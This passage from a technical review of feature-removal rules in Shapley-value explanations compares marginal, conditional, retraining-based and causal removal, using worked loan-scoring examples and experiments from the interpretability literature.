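With the surrogate, income scores 3.5 and home ownership 1.5, as under conditional removal. Retraining swaps the two scores, although the lender's formula uses only income. For an applicant with a high income and no home, the lender's model gives 10 but a new model trained with both features gives 0, so the scores from retraining would explain a prediction that the lender never made.

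Real models are rarely this wrong, but they are never exactly optimal. Chen and colleagues argue that separately trained models will be suboptimal and unrelated to the original, so treating them as an explanation of it is unsatisfying. A change in v might come from the information in a feature, or from the learning algorithm happening to do better or worse with fewer features. Retraining therefore describes the data and the learning procedure. That is useful to someone deciding which data to collect, but an applicant who wants to know why the lender refused a loan needs an explanation of the model in use.

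### The drug-consumption experiment

Frye and colleagues tested how close retraining comes to conditional removal for a good model. They trained a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, to predict LSD use from the ten features of the drug data. The forest was right for 82.2% of the people in the test data, compared with about 57% for always guessing the more common answer.

They then trained a new forest for every set of features, 2^10 = 1,024 in all. They measured the accuracy each forest would have if it sampled its answers from its predicted probabilities. With this accuracy as v(S), the Shapley value of a feature is the average gain in accuracy from adding it to the training data. For comparison, they computed global Shapley values for the original forest, using both marginal and conditional removal. They estimated the conditional averages from matching rows.

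The scores from retraining agreed with the conditional scores of the original forest, and the marginal scores differed from both. This is what the theory predicts for a nearly optimal model. The conditions favoured this result, though, because with only ten yes-or-no features, a forest can come close to the best possible predictions for each set of features. The scores are also averages over many people, and averages can agree even when explanations of individual predictions do not.

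Covert and colleagues trained a model on census data with 12 features to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained a separate model for every set of features. For each of 256 people, they measured how much the scores from other removal rules differed from those of the separate models. The surrogate came closest on average, but it occasionally made large errors. Marginal removal was sometimes competitive, while fixed values and uniform draws usually gave very different scores. The surrogate learned from the original model and the separate models learned from true incomes, so the similarity of their scores suggests that the original model was reasonably accurate, but it doesn't show that the two procedures would agree for an inaccurate model.

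### Cheaper training and additive models

Each added feature doubles the number of separate models. LOCO needs only the full model plus one per feature, and a surrogate adds just one model. But even with a surrogate, computing a Shapley value requires evaluating v(S) for many sets and repeating this for every new case.

FastSHAP, from 2022, moves this work into training as well. It trains a network that takes a case x and returns all its scores at once. With v shifted so that v(none) = 0, training minimises

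E[(v(S) − sum of the scores of x for the features in S)²]

over cases and over sets drawn with KernelSHAP's weights. KernelSHAP solves this regression separately for each case, whereas FastSHAP learns one function for all of them. The values v(S) come from a surrogate.

*InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) replaces FastSHAP's unrestricted network with an additive model, a sum of terms that each depend on one feature or a small group of features. During training, a term is included in the sum only if S contains all of its features. A feature's score is its own term plus an equal share of every group term that includes it. This score is the exact Shapley value if v contains no interactions among groups larger than the model allows.

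For the loan applicant (1,1), conditional removal gives three terms: 5 for income, 3 for home ownership and −3 for the pair. Keeping only home ownership gives a sum of 3, which matches v(2) − v(none) = 8 − 5, and keeping both features gives 5. Splitting the pair's −3 equally gives income 3.5 and home ownership 1.5, as before. The pair needs a term even though f uses only income, because the two features carry overlapping information that would otherwise count twice. Enouen and Liu call this a redundant interaction. Without the pair's term, income would have the same score for every applicant with a high income, but the correct scores are 3.5 for those who own a home and 6.5 for those who don't.

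On synthetic data with ten features, InstaSHAP learned Shapley values with smaller errors than FastSHAP. Enouen and Liu also compared the accuracy of additive models and ordinary neural networks. The bike-sharing row shows error as a percentage of the variance in demand, and the other two rows show accuracy. The bird images come from 200 species, and the additive models for them use square patches of the image as features.

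| Task | Ordinary network | Single-feature terms only | With group terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike demand (error) | 6.59% | 17.4% | 6.23% |
| Tree species (accuracy) | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Bird species (accuracy) | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |

On the two tabular tasks, terms for small groups of features were enough to match the network. Enouen and Liu conclude that in such cases it is better to train an interpretable model than to explain an opaque one. They take the gap on the bird images as strong evidence that SHAP scores oversimplify the network, but add that a different additive architecture might narrow the gap.

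On this basis, they propose a general check that treats SHAP explanations as trustworthy if an additive model can easily match the original model's accuracy or reproduce its predictions. Reproducing the predictions is the stronger test, because an additive model can be just as accurate as the original and still make different predictions for many individual cases.

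## Removed features and inputs unlike the training data

Fixed baselines and marginal removal both combine the kept values of the case being explained with replacement values from elsewhere. When features depend on one another, some of the resulting combinations never occur. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both gender and pregnancy status. If random draws replace pregnancy status, the model has to make predictions for pregnant men. Such inputs are out-of-distribution, meaning they are unlike the model's training data.

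Training compares a model's outputs with true outcomes only for the rows in the data, so it doesn't directly test the outputs for combinations of feature values that don't appear there. A linear model applies the same coefficients to every input, but a tree ensemble or neural network is flexible enough to fit the data well and still give almost any output for other inputs.

The loan table contains all four combinations of income and home ownership, so we need to change it to see the effect. Suppose the two features always coincide. Half of the applicants are (1,1) with a score of 10, and the other half are (0,0) with a score of 0. To explain the applicant (1,1), marginal removal also needs f(1,0) and f(0,1), which no training row determines. The Shapley formula gives

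score of income = 2.5 + ¼ [f(1,0) − f(0,1)]

score of home ownership = 2.5 − ¼ [f(1,0) − f(0,1)]

The lender's formula, 10 × x1, returns 10 and 0 for the two missing combinations, so income scores 5 and home ownership scores 0. A flexible model trained on the same rows might return 4 and 8 for those combinations, which gives scores of 1.5 and 3.5. In both models, the difference between the two scores comes entirely from predictions for combinations that no applicant has. Conditional removal doesn't use those predictions and gives each feature 2.5.

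Removing a feature can therefore change the output because the model loses information it needs or because the resulting input is unlike its training data. A single score combines both effects, so researchers need extra evidence to separate them.

### The argument against permuting features

Hooker and Mentch separate them for the permutation test, which shuffles one feature's column and measures how much the model's loss grows. They generated data from a formula they knew:

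y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0·x6 + 0.5·x7 + 0.8·x8 + 1.2·x9 + 1.5·x10 + a little noise

Every feature was uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The features were independent, except that x1 and x2 had a correlation of either 0 or 0.9. For each setting, random forests, small neural networks and linear models were trained on 2,000 rows, and the features were ranked by permutation importance.

All three kinds of model ranked the features by their coefficients when the features were independent. When x1 and x2 had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked both above x3, x4 and x5, which have the same coefficient as x1 and x2, and often above x9, which has a larger one. The linear models kept the correct order.

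For a linear model fitted by least squares, the expected permutation importance of a feature is

2 × (its coefficient)² × (sum of its squared deviations from its mean)

Correlation doesn't appear in this expression. Permuting features in the true formula would therefore rank them correctly at any correlation, so the inflated ranks must come from the fitted forests and networks. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019), a revised version of the paper, concludes that large errors require both correlated features and a flexible model.

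A smaller simulation shows how the errors arise in a forest. The outcome is x1 plus noise, x2 has no effect, and x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.9. The 200 training points lie close to the diagonal of a square, but the shuffled points fill the whole square. In the empty corner where x1 is high and x2 is low, each tree predicts an average of training outcomes from one end of the diagonal or the other, so some trees predict high values and others low ones. Moving a point into the corner by changing x2 alone therefore changes the forest's prediction, which makes x2 look important. Neural networks fail differently, and when Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on such data, the networks' predictions disagreed much more away from the diagonal than near it.

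In a variant where x1 and x2 had coefficients of 0.8, larger samples eliminated the inflation when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong, with some remaining at 5,000 rows.

Hooker and Mentch recommend drawing the shuffled feature's values conditionally on the other features, or training a new model after removing or shuffling the feature. In their simulations, these alternatives ranked the features in the same order. The revised paper describes drawing conditionally and then retraining as essentially the gold standard. It warns that retraining on a shuffled feature can still mislead when the data contain little signal.

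The alternatives also measure a different quantity. In a linear model, conditional importance replaces the feature's variance with the variance that remains once the other features are known. For two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.9, the remaining variance is 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the original. Both features can then rank below an independent feature with a much smaller coefficient. On a dataset of hourly bicycle rentals with 14 features, temperature ranked high in the usual permutation test for forests but low when Hooker and Mentch retrained the forest after shuffling. They see this as a danger for anyone who uses the scores to select features. But temperature may have ranked low after retraining because other features carry similar information, so we can't tell from the two rankings alone how much of the gap comes from inputs unlike the training data.

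### An outlier detector that meets artificial outliers

Frye and colleagues tested local explanations on data for which they knew the correct explanation. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. Every point has a hidden value z, either 0 or 1. In 99% of the points, all 20 features are noisy readings of z. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features are readings of the opposite value. A correct explanation of why a point is an outlier should therefore give its five largest scores to the first five features.

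They repeated this at several noise levels, with standard deviations from 0.01 to 0.15. At each level they trained an isolation forest, a tree ensemble that detects outliers, and it classified every point correctly. Yet with marginal removal, the five features with the highest Shapley values were the wrong five for about a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. In one example, feature 7 scored higher than features 2, 4 and 5. Conditional removal had a far lower error rate across the range of noise levels.

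The errors come from splicing, which combines one point's values for the kept features with another point's values for the removed ones. Suppose a point has z = 1 and only features 6 to 10 are kept, all of them close to 1. Nearly every real point with these values also has its other features close to 1, so conditional removal almost always fills in an ordinary point. Marginal removal draws from all the data, and half of the time it draws a point whose features are close to 0. The spliced point then has five features near 1 and fifteen near 0, a mixture found only in outliers. When Frye and colleagues examined sets that included none of the first five features, the forest's outputs under marginal removal often indicated an outlier, even though the features responsible for the real anomaly had all been removed.

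Frye and colleagues present this as uncontrolled behaviour outside the training data. However, the forest was arguably working correctly, because a point with such a mixture really is unusual. The fault lies in the comparison, since showing what makes a point abnormal requires comparing it with normal points, and marginal removal supplied abnormal ones.

The setup favoured conditional removal because Frye and colleagues knew the distribution and sampled from it directly, so their conditional averages had none of the estimation errors that real data would introduce.

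### Features with a negative share of accuracy

Frye and colleagues also found a problem with global scores, which they computed by averaging the Shapley values for the probability that the model gives to the true label. These scores add up to the model's accuracy when its answers are sampled from its probabilities, minus the accuracy it would have without information about the case. A negative score suggests that a feature makes the model less accurate.

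Their first example has two yes-or-no features, which they suggest reading as whether a disease is severe and whether treatment is intensive. Severe cases usually get intensive treatment, and the label is whether the patient dies. The following illustrative numbers have the same structure.

| Severe disease | Intensive treatment | Share of patients | Probability of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.45 | 0.2 |
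| No | Yes | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Yes | No | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.45 | 0.8 |

A model that returns exactly these probabilities gets the following global scores.

| Removal rule | Severity | Treatment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.217 | −0.023 | 0.194 |
| Conditional | 0.140 | 0.054 | 0.194 |

The model lowers its predicted risk of death by 0.1 for patients who receive intensive treatment. But 73% of these patients die, because most of them are severely ill. The adjustment alone moves the prediction away from the usual outcome, so marginal removal gives treatment a negative score. Conditional removal also counts what treatment indicates about how ill the patient probably is, and this effect outweighs the adjustment.

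Frye and colleagues attribute the negative score to the weight that marginal removal puts on rare combinations, such as a mild case with intensive treatment that ends in death. But the model here is correct for all four kinds of patient, including the rare ones, and the decision tree in their example also matched the process that generated the data. A negative score can therefore appear even when the model makes no errors on rare inputs, because marginal removal ignores the dependence between features.

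The same pattern appeared in real data. A neural network classified abalone as older or younger than the median age from eight features, with 78% accuracy. The features include four weights and three lengths, which are closely related, so a spliced row can describe an impossible animal, such as a long one that weighs almost nothing. Under marginal removal, one feature had a large negative score, while all the conditional scores were positive. Some of that negative score may come from poor predictions on impossible animals, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

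### Black patches and dropped patches

In images, the reaction to strange inputs can be large enough to swamp the loss of information. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call the resulting distortion missingness bias. They compared two image classifiers of similar size, trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture and so needs a picture without holes. ViT-S is a vision transformer, which handles removal differently:

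1. It divides the picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels.
2. It turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also records the patch's position.
3. It passes the tokens through attention layers, which accept any number of them.

To remove a patch, Jain and colleagues deleted its token after the second step. The other tokens kept their positions, and the model received no replacement value. For ResNet-50, they blacked out the patches instead. They removed increasing numbers of patches from 10,000 pictures and compared three measures.

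| Measure | ResNet-50, patches painted black | ViT-S, patches dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of predictions over the classes | Collapses towards a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton | Stays roughly even |
| Share of pictures whose predicted class changes | Rises quickly, even if the least relevant patches go first | Stays low even when large parts are missing |
| Similarity in meaning between the old and new class | Largely gone once a quarter of the picture is black | New class usually stays related |

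A picture with scattered black squares looks somewhat like a crossword. A background patch may get a high score from ResNet-50 because the black square that replaced it pushed the prediction towards "crossword puzzle", whatever the patch contained.

The comparison changes both the architecture and the removal rule, so Jain and colleagues also tested ViT-S with patches painted black. It did better than ResNet-50 but worse than ViT-S with dropped patches, which suggests that both changes help. Results were similar for three other convolutional networks and for fills with the average colour or random colours. Blurring reduced the bias but leaves some of the removed content visible.

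They then tested how this affects LIME by explaining each prediction with eight fill colours and measuring how far the top-ranked patches agreed for each of the 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the agreement was barely higher than between random rankings. For ViT-S with dropped patches, the agreement was perfect because no fill colour is used, so it doesn't show that the explanations are right.

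A second test removed the top-ranked patches and counted how many predictions changed. Jain and colleagues compared each model's own LIME ranking with one from a copy trained with a different random seed, one from the other architecture and a random one. On ViT-S the model's own ranking changed predictions fastest, but on ResNet-50 all four rankings changed them at about the same rate. On ResNet-50 the test itself removes patches by blacking them out, so the lack of difference there could come from the explanations, the test or both.

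Training with half the patches removed made ResNet-50 much more stable, and its own ranking then did best. The same training made little difference to ViT-S. But the retrained ResNet-50 is a different model, so its explanations may not apply to the original.

### Correcting the outputs

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, try to reduce the bias without changing the model or the replacement values. Their method, MCal, corrects the model's outputs afterwards. A classifier with m classes produces m raw scores, called logits, before converting them to probabilities. MCal replaces the list of logits z with

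R(z) = W·z + b

where W is an m-by-m table of weights and b is a list of m constants. With two classes, this adds six numbers to the model. To choose them, MCal runs the unchanged classifier on inputs with randomly removed features and adjusts W and b until the corrected outputs predict the class that the classifier gave to the complete input. The training loss is convex, which means that it has no misleading local minimum in which the search could get stuck. Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each share of removed features, because the bias varies with that share.

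They measured missingness bias by how far the frequencies of the predicted classes move when features are missing:

bias = sum over classes of p′ × log(p′ / p)

Here p is the share of complete inputs that the model assigns to a class, and p′ is the share it assigns to that class after features are removed. The bias is zero when removing features doesn't change these shares.

The experiments cover eight medical datasets. A vision transformer classified brain scans, chest X-rays and tissue images, with black patches replacing the removed parts. The language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered two sets of medical exam questions, with a placeholder replacing removed words. XGBoost, a tree ensemble, made predictions from three tables, with mean values replacing removed ones. MCal consistently reduced the measured bias and often beat retraining on incomplete inputs, although retraining did better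 on the brain scans. XGBoost's built-in handling of missing values made the bias worse on two of the three tables. MCal didn't reduce accuracy on complete inputs. On the brain scans, it also made the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest better at preserving the original prediction alone.

The measure has weaknesses as a target. Suppose 70% of scans are healthy and a method hides almost the whole scan. The best guess for every patient is then "healthy", so the predicted frequencies move from 70% and 30% to 100% and 0%, and the measured bias is log(1/0.7), about 0.36. This shift comes from lost information, not from a reaction to a strange input. A model that swapped "tumour" and "healthy" on an equal mix of scans would have a measured bias of zero, because the predicted frequencies wouldn't change.

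MCal's training target is more informative than the measure because it compares predictions case by case. The target resembles that of a surrogate model, but MCal can only rescale and mix the logits that the original model produces from the altered input. If the black patches make two kinds of scan produce the same logits, no choice of W and b can separate them. MCal's success on these datasets suggests that much of the distortion was a regular shift that a linear correction could undo.

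Sridhar and colleagues also note that MCal requires the logits, which some commercial services don't provide, and that it can overfit when there are many classes (with 1,000 classes, W and b contain about a million numbers). For such cases, they suggest penalising large weights or correcting each class separately. They caution that a linear correction may not be enough for other kinds of model.

In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) show that the inputs used for explanations also make a model's confidence unreliable, and prove that this lowers the quality of the explanations. Their method, ReCalX, recalibrates the confidence, while MCal targets the shift towards particular classes.

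### When unusual inputs matter to an auditor

Hooker and colleagues criticize only one use of importance scores, which is to estimate what the same calculation would give for the true relationship between features and outcome. By that standard, a forest's response to x2 in a corner with no training data is an error. They contrast this use with a "model audit", which describes how the fitted model behaves. In an audit, the forest's response to x2 in that corner is a fact about the model, whatever the true relationship is.

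A model's behaviour on inputs unlike its training data can matter in practice. A lender whose training data contained no home owners with low incomes will still have to score one who applies. Applicants can also enter false values, and a broken sensor can produce a combination of readings that has never occurred before. An explanation that used only realistic inputs would leave out how the model responds in these cases.

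Marginal scores are a poor way to find such problems, though. They average the model's outputs for strange inputs with those for ordinary ones, and the strange inputs, made by random splicing, may not resemble the mistakes or frauds that will occur. Frye and colleagues similarly object that splicing isn't a controlled study of how a model depends on its inputs. An auditor can learn more by choosing unusual combinations of feature values that might occur and running the model on each.

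### Errors in conditional estimates

Conditional removal avoids strange inputs only if its estimate of the data distribution is good. In *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) examine how the usual estimates fail, and prove that a surrogate which minimises its training loss perfectly gives the same answers as counting matching rows. If no two applicants in the data share a value on any feature, any single feature is enough to identify a training applicant. Such a surrogate can then return that applicant's full prediction from one feature, so it gives all features equal scores, as exact matching does. Limiting the surrogate's flexibility can prevent this memorisation, and errors on new cases reveal it. Frye and colleagues' surrogates did well on test data, so memorisation was probably not a serious problem for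 them.

According to Yeh and colleagues, the generative autoencoder that Frye and colleagues used can also change the values of features it was supposed to keep. Sampling takes about 10 to 100 runs of the explained model for each set of features, while a fixed baseline needs one.

Even an exact conditional average can depend heavily on unreliable outputs. If an applicant has a rare combination of kept values, the average covers only applicants who share it, and the model had few such cases to learn from. Yeh and colleagues propose a value function that uses both the model's output for an input and how common that input is, so that outputs for rare inputs have less influence. This function does not satisfy all the axioms that Baseline Shapley does.

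A conditional method can also create the inputs it is meant to avoid. A common one predicts a feature from the others, shuffles the prediction errors among the rows and adds them back to the predictions. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, tried it on two features that range from 0 to 1 with a correlation of 0.95. The new points stayed closer to the data than fully shuffled ones, but some still fell outside the possible range, because an error that is plausible in the middle of the range can push a prediction near 1 above 1.

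Borgonovo and colleagues instead shuffle the errors on the normal scale that a Gaussian copula uses, then convert the results back, which keeps every value within the range of the data. They prove that the new rows follow the original distribution if a Gaussian copula describes the dependence between the features. Otherwise, the values stay in range, but their combinations may be unrealistic.

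## Whether a feature the model never uses can be important

Marginal and conditional removal would give different scores even if researchers could compute both perfectly. For the loan applicant (1,1), home ownership scores 0 under marginal removal and 1.5 under conditional removal, although the formula 10 × x1 doesn't use it. Each score is correct under its own rule, so more data or better estimates can't settle which one to use. Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should describe how the model calculates its output or what can be learned about that output from each feature.

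### The case for a score of zero

Janzing and colleagues object that conditional removal gives credit to features a model doesn't use, as do Sundararajan and Najmi. They argue that an explanation concerns the model's output, so if changing home ownership never changes that output, home ownership contributed nothing to it and should get a score of zero.

The credit can be large. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, works it out for a linear model with two features, each rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the model ignores feature 1 and the features have correlation r, conditional removal gives

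score of feature 1 = (r / 2) × (coefficient of feature 2) × (value of feature 1)

In the loan data, the correlation is 0.6. After rescaling, income has a coefficient of 5 and the applicant's home ownership has a value of 1, so home ownership scores 0.3 × 5 × 1 = 1.5, as before.

Shapley's axioms don't forbid this. The one that gives zero to a feature that makes no difference is a condition on v, as *The Explanation Game* (2019), by Luke Merrick and Ankur Taly, makes explicit. Janzing and colleagues suggest treating v as a function of switches, one for each feature, that are on when the feature is kept. For the loan applicant, the function looks like this:

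| Income | Home ownership | v, marginal | v, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | Removed | 5 | 5 |
| Kept | Removed | 10 | 10 |
| Removed | Kept | 5 | 8 |
| Kept | Kept | 10 | 10 |

In the marginal column, the switch for home ownership never changes v. In the conditional column, it raises v from 5 to 8 when income is off, so the axiom doesn't apply there. The Shapley values of both columns satisfy all of Shapley's axioms.

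Requiring zero credit for home ownership takes a further axiom about f, such as the dummy axiom that Sundararajan and Najmi use for Baseline Shapley. Someone who wants to credit informative features will reject that axiom, so pointing out that conditional removal violates it only restates the disagreement.

The argument for giving an unused feature a score of zero is convincing when someone needs to know what a program does with its inputs. If a clerk corrects an applicant's home ownership field, the loan score stays the same, but an importance score of 1.5 for that field could lead the applicant to expect it to change. The argument is harder to apply when two features are so closely related that no real case shows which one the model uses.

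### Models that no real case can tell apart

Frye and colleagues argue that a feature's credit should depend on how the model behaves, so two models that give the same output for every case that can occur should get the same explanation. Conditional removal guarantees this because it averages only over cases that can occur, while marginal removal also uses outputs for cases that can't.

Exact copies show the difference most clearly. Suppose again that income and home ownership always coincide, so half of the applicants are (1,1) and half are (0,0). Three lenders use the formulas 10 × x1, 10 × x2 and 10 × x1 × x2. All three give 10 to every (1,1) applicant and 0 to every (0,0) applicant. The scores for an applicant with (1,1) are:

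| Model | Marginal: income | Marginal: home | Conditional: income | Conditional: home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × x1 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 × x2 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 × x1 × x2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The marginal scores depend on which formula the model uses, even though no applicant could tell the formulas apart. Janzing and colleagues use the model in the top row, without the factor of 10, as their main example against conditional removal, because x2 gets credit although the formula contains only x1. Both sides therefore accept these numbers but draw opposite conclusions.

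If a fault sets the income field to 0 for a (1,1) applicant, the first lender's score drops to 0 and the second lender's stays at 10. An engineer might need to know about this difference, which the marginal scores reflect but the equal conditional scores can't.

Frye and colleagues' argument also applies only to models that behave identically on real data. In the original loan data, one applicant in five has only one of the two features, so 10 × x1 and 10 × x2 give those applicants different scores. The argument therefore doesn't require home ownership to get credit in the first model, but conditional removal still gives it 1.5. Defending that number requires a broader claim, which Frye and colleagues also make, that importance scores should measure how much a model depends on the information in a feature, whichever input supplies it.

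### A model that no longer responds to sex

Frye and colleagues tested their argument on American census data from 1994. They trained a neural network on 13 features to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and it was right for 85% of people in the test data. They then trained it further to suppress its dependence on sex. The altered network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people and was just as accurate.

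With marginal removal, the score for sex fell to zero, while conditional removal gave similar explanations for the two networks. Frye and colleagues conclude that marginal removal can hide a bias that remains in the predictions, since two models that behave alike on the data have the same gender bias. A developer could exploit this to make a discriminatory model look fair.

The conditional score also has limits as evidence of bias. It can be large for any model whose predictions are related to sex, including one that relies on hours worked and never receives sex as an input. An auditor can tell from the score that sex helps predict the model's output, but not whether the two are related through a factor the auditor would consider legitimate.

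Conditional scores can also change more than they did in this experiment. Yeh and colleagues compared two networks, both trained on census data, that agreed on more than 99% of test cases. Estimates of the conditional score for sex were less than half as large for the second network, and the marginal score became negative. Frye and colleagues' guarantee doesn't rule out such differences, because it covers exact conditional averages for models that agree on every possible case.

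### Three experiments with different goals

Chen and colleagues (2020) argue that neither rule is right in general. They recommend marginal removal for explanations that are "true to the model" and conditional removal for those that are "true to the data", and support this with three experiments.

The first gives an example from real data of an unused feature getting credit. Its linear model, trained on 25,535 participants in an American health survey, predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body-mass index was not an input to the model but was scored anyway. It got zero under marginal removal. Under conditional removal it got a substantial score, because it is correlated with the model's inputs, and the other features' scores became relatively smaller.

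Chen and colleagues think this is useful for detecting bias, since a model can depend implicitly on a sensitive feature that its developers excluded. They add that a simple correlation analysis can also find features that stand in for the excluded one.

The second experiment used a logistic regression that predicted whether borrowers on LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, would default. For each applicant, Chen and colleagues ranked the features by their marginal and by their conditional Shapley values. They then replaced up to ten features with their averages, in the order of each ranking, and measured how far the predicted log-odds of default fell. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

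The test almost guarantees this result. The log-odds in a logistic regression are a linear function of the features, so setting a feature to its mean lowers them by exactly the feature's marginal score. The experiment therefore confirms that marginal scores predict the effect of editing the model's inputs. It provides less evidence about what applicants should do, because they can't control some features, such as age, and a real change in one feature can alter others.

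In the third experiment, Chen and colleagues looked for genes that determine how a cancer responds to drugs. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia and chose 40 at random as the true causes. They simulated the drug response as the sum of those 40 measurements plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso model, a linear regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of their scores.

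Conditional removal found more of the 40 genes than marginal removal at every position in the ranking, and both did better than chance. When several genes are correlated, Lasso tends to keep one and drop the rest, and the one it keeps may not be a true cause. Unlike marginal removal, conditional removal gives the dropped genes some credit, which helps a biologist who wants candidates for further tests and doesn't care about this particular model.

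But switching the model from Lasso to Elastic Net had much the same effect. Elastic Net adds a second penalty, on the squares of the coefficients, which makes the regression share weight among correlated genes. Marginal removal found more of the true genes with Elastic Net than with Lasso, and Chen and colleagues judged this about as effective as using conditional removal. Preparing the conditional scores took six hours on a laptop, while tuning and fitting Elastic Net took seconds. So the experiment supports spreading credit among correlated genes when the aim is discovery, but either the model or the explanation method can spread it.

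Chen and colleagues suggest avoiding the choice by rewriting the model in terms of independent underlying factors. Both rules would then give the same scores, though a reader would have to understand the factors.

### Which features belong in the explanation

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that neither rule is satisfactory. Marginal removal gives the model inputs unlike its training data, and conditional removal makes the scores depend on which features someone decides to include.

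The mortality experiment already showed this when body-mass index took credit from the model's own inputs. Kumar and colleagues show that adding an exact copy of a feature is enough. Suppose the lender's database records home ownership in two columns. The copy adds no information and the formula is still 10 × x1, but there are now three features to put in order:

- Income comes before both columns in a third of the orders, where it adds 5, and after at least one of them in the rest, where it adds 2. It scores 5/3 + 4/3 = 3.
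- Each ownership column adds 3 if it comes first, which happens in a third of the orders, and nothing otherwise. It scores 1.

Income's score has dropped from 3.5 to 3, and the total for home ownership has risen from 1.5 to 2. Under marginal removal, the scores would be 5, 0 and 0. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of the same function could therefore give different results if one of the columns were a sensitive feature and the other a harmless-looking substitute.

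They accept that crediting an unused feature can be useful, because it can reveal that a model relies on a proxy, as in redlining, where lenders used a person's neighbourhood in ways that discriminated by race. But they object that Shapley values provide no way to decide which related features to treat as separate players. Chen and colleagues reply that both kinds of score are meaningful in the right context. That answers the claim that the choice of rule is a fatal flaw, but someone who chooses conditional removal still has to decide which columns to include.

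### Putting causes first

One way to decide between related features is to use knowledge of which causes the other. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) does this by changing the summary. The ordinary Shapley value gives every order of the features equal weight, while an asymmetric Shapley value gives weight only to some orders, such as those in which causes come before their effects. The scores still add up to the same total, but two features that make the same difference to every set can get different scores.

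In the loan example, suppose that owning a home raises people's incomes, perhaps because some owners rent out rooms. Home ownership then always comes first, so with conditional removal it gets 8 − 5 = 3 and income gets 10 − 8 = 2. If income leads to home ownership instead, income gets 5 and home ownership gets 0.

Frye, Rowat and Feige applied this to a census model similar to the one above. They placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, such as education, marital status and occupation. Sex had a fairly small score under ordinary conditional removal, but the largest score of all features under the asymmetric version. Because sex entered before marital status, occupation and working hours, it got credit for the information it carries about them.

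The opposite order answers a different question about discrimination. In simulated college admissions data, 62% of men and 38% of women were admitted, but only because women applied more often to the more competitive department. In a second dataset, men also benefited from referrals that the data didn't record. Frye, Rowat and Feige trained a network on each dataset and placed department before gender, so that gender got credit only for what it added once the department was known. Gender's score was zero for the first network and positive for the second. Its ordinary Shapley value was nonzero for both, so it didn't distinguish them. The test depends on first judging, on grounds the scores can't provide, that choice of department is a fair influence on admission.

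### Causal removal

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep the ordinary average over orders and change the removal rule instead. Causal removal averages over the values the removed features would have if someone set the kept features in the world:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(features in S = values of x)]

Janzing and colleagues apply the same do-operator to the fields that a program reads, where changing one field doesn't change the others. Heskes and colleagues apply it to the applicant's actual income and home. If one of these affects the other, setting the first can also change the second.

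For the applicant (1,1), only v(2) depends on how home ownership and income are causally related. If home ownership causes income, making everyone a home owner raises the share of high incomes to four in five, so v(2) = 8. If income causes home ownership, or a third factor such as age causes both, making everyone a home owner doesn't change their incomes, and v(2) stays at 5. The table compares the resulting scores with the asymmetric ones, which use conditional removal.

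| How the features are related | Causal removal: income, home | Asymmetric: income, home |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership causes income | 3.5, 1.5 | 2, 3 |
| Income causes ownership | 5, 0 | 5, 0 |
| A third factor causes both | 5, 0 | 3.5, 1.5 |
| Each influences the other | 3.5, 1.5 | 3.5, 1.5 |

Every row uses the same model, applicant and data. Under causal removal, an unused feature gets credit only if changing it would change something the model uses. Heskes and colleagues call this the feature's indirect effect. The direct effect is the change in the output when only that feature's value changes, and for home ownership it is always zero.

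They criticise how the asymmetric method handles the third row. When a third factor causes both features, neither comes before the other in the causal order, so the method uses ordinary conditional scores and assigns home ownership an effect it doesn't have.

Asymmetric scores can also change sharply when an analyst adds a causal arrow between two features that don't influence each other. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent features is 1, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. When the output is 1, each feature scores ¼. If the analyst adds an arrow from feature 1 to feature 2, feature 1's score falls to 0 and feature 2's rises to ½. Scores from causal removal stay at ¼.

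Analysts rarely know the full causal structure, so Heskes and colleagues ask for less:

1. Sort the features into groups, with causes in earlier groups than their effects.
2. For each group, say whether its features are correlated because of a hidden common cause or because they influence one another.
3. Go through the groups in order and draw the removed features in each, given the values in the groups that can affect it. If the features within a group influence one another, also take into account the kept features in that group.

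When all features are in a single group, the procedure gives marginal removal if a hidden common cause produces the correlations, and conditional removal if the features influence each other. Both rules are therefore special cases of the procedure, each correct as a causal description under a different assumption about the source of the correlations.

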